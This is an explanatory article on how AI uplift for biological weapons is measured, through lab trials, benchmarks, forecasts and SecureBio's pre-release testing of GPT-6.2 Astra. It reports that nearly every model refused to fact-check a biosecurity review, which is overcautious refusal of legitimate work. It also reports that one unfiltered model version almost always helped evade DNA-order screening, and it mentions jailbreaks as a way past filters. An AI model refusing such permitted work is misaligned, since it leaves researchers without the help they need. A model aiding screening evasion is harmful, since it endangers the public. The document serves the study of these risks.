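The objection weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a model is good at steps that would plausibly help an attacker, the existence of other routes doesn't make it safer. If it fails at every step the experts thought of, an attacker might still use it for a step they missed.

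### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Trials with people test whether a user can draw on a model's skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran it over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their plan before participants started.

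The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biology or a related science. They randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models and could then attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

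The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

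| Share completing all three core tasks | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What surveyed experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The models made no significant difference, and their users did far worse than either forecast. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Doubling the odds of success would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Tripling the odds would have raised the rate to about 17%, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. The result is therefore much better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

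There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A gap in success rates that large in the models' favour would appear about 6% of the time if models made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable than it seems because excluding people who dropped out can unbalance the groups. The researchers also compared several tasks, so one significant result could be due to chance.

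The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These results are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that using models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

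The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials from suppliers, and did a simplified version of the DNA task. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success at producing the virus after the sessions ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants couldn't ask another person for help or study the techniques at home.

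The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The preregistration and blind assessment matter more than that assurance, because they left little room for anyone to influence the main result.

### The same models on computer-based tasks

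*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used several of the same models. In that trial, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. Ten people without a science background took the written tests, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a science background and programming experience, did the longer practical tasks, usually one each.

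The fourfold figure has a margin of error of 2.6 to 6.9 times, so this benefit was clearly larger than any that Hong and colleagues detected. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also depend on only ten people, however many questions each answered.

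The tasks themselves probably explain most of the difference between the two trials. A novice can get the mark on a written test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory the novice has to carry out the answer physically, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. A high score on a written test is therefore good evidence that a novice could get a similar answer from the model, but much weaker evidence that the novice could do the laboratory work.

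The UK's AI Security Institute reports larger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. This result, too, is mainly about written work. The article also quotes the institute's finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but the quotation includes no success rate or comparison with novices who had only the internet.

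In cybersecurity, the gap between answering questions about an attack and carrying one out should be smaller, because the attack takes place on a computer. The institute commissioned RAND to test this in a trial. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) focuses on people below expert level, for whom the evidence was especially thin.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

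Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* offers this as another explanation for the laboratory result, which some people took as proof that AI can't replace hands-on experience.

They concentrated on the DNA task, where most of the model group got stuck. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do on a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials seemed to have chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked laboratory skill.

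But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started this way and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It covers only one of the three core tasks, but it shows that the trial's low success rate reflected the quality of the models' advice as well as the participants' manual skill.

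Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A new trial would therefore probably find more uplift than the 2025 one, though nobody can work out how much from transcripts.

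### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down, such as how dough should feel when it has been kneaded enough. If building biological weapons requires a lot of it, a model could answer every written question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner.

Hong and colleagues found some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, participants with access to AI models came to think them less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells.

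Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue with other SecureBio scientists that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
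| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for beginners, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it. They say that training material for basic skills is easy to find, that beginners can become competent within weeks, and that many procedures tolerate mistakes. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year.

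Both groups of students are a poor guide to how someone working alone would perform. They have teachers, working equipment and classmates who notice their mistakes, while an attacker who wants to stay hidden gives up most of that help. Beginners who can manage each technique on its own may still fail when they have to combine several, because one mistake can spoil weeks of work.

The trial is more relevant because its participants had no teachers, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But hardly anyone completed the full sequence, and bad advice from models can't explain the failures in the internet group, which had no access to models.

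The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the simplest harmful route needs only basic skills. SecureBio's scientists have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, so their opinion deserves weight. Outsiders can't easily check it, because a full justification would have to describe the route. A developer would be unwise to base a safety decision on inexperience alone, but Jia and colleagues don't show that inexperience is a weak barrier for most people.

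### Obstacles outside the test

A person with the right skills still needs materials, equipment, money and a way to avoid attention. Writers at Harvard's Belfer Center imagine an attack by someone with minimal training and "only determination and technology", and they consider it closer than policymakers assume. The laboratory trial can't show whether they are right, because Active Site supplied everything such a person would first have to obtain.

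Forecasts give a rough idea of how much these obstacles matter. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, researchers asked the trial's forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that models made success five times as likely. The forecasters associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

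A fivefold benefit in the laboratory would therefore raise risk by much less than fivefold. For example, if novices accounted for a quarter of the existing risk and models made that part five times larger, the total would double. The forecasters may have reasoned quite differently, and they had greatly overestimated how many of the trial's participants would succeed. Their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's estimates, but the forecasts could still be wrong.

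A model could also raise the risk without giving anyone real skill. Ackerman and colleagues note that access to a model may make attackers more confident of success and so more willing to try. Neither benchmarks nor trials with paid volunteers measure this effect.

### Combining the evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra

No single test covers all four premises, so an assessor has to combine several kinds of evidence. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far the measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in or near biodefence for about 15 years. The notes behind the review cover benchmarks, trials with people, screening of DNA orders, removal of knowledge from models, and company policies. Most of that material concerns what happens between a correct answer and an attack.

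Turner also found that people can't always get a capable model to help them. When he asked AI models to fact-check a draft of the review, nearly every one he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he eventually checked the facts himself. A determined attacker might have kept looking for a more permissive model.

SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an outside tester can separate what a model can do from what it will do for a user. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

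The testers used four kinds of evidence: knowledge tests, practical tasks, refusal tests, and questioning by their own virologists. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. It tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, and its results on one task, evading the screening of DNA orders, show why that matters:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
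|---|---|
| No biological safeguards (never released) | 0% |
| Company's filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Company's filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full safeguards, as for the public | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on this task, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. It was also strong at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and in some cases beat the published results. Its knowledge scores changed unevenly, and SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models.

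The most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra almost always helped with the screening task when OpenAI's filters were off. Earlier models had refused under the same conditions. Testing only the public version would have missed this, because the filters blocked every request. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused. The fix matters because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers.

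SecureBio's knowledge scores leave out refused questions, so they don't show how much help a member of the public would get. Its finding of no distinct jump is also vulnerable to the ratchet effect, because it is based on comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with earlier models.

None of the four kinds of evidence shows what a beginner could do in a laboratory with this model. The virologists' questioning comes closest to showing how useful the model would be to an expert. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, staff experts observed "meaningful expert uplift" but found that the model still needed human judgement. They formed that impression while using the model, and such impressions can change considerably within a few weeks, as they did among the laboratory trial's participants.

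SecureBio had 18 days between first access and final report, so it could not have run an eight-week trial. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year instead, to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict what people can do. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology tests. Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost, and expects trials with experts working on new weapons to be much harder to run than trials with novices.

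His schedule would leave each new model in use for months before a trial tested it. He accepts that delay for models people use through a company's service, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial goes badly. The plan would not work for a downloadable model.
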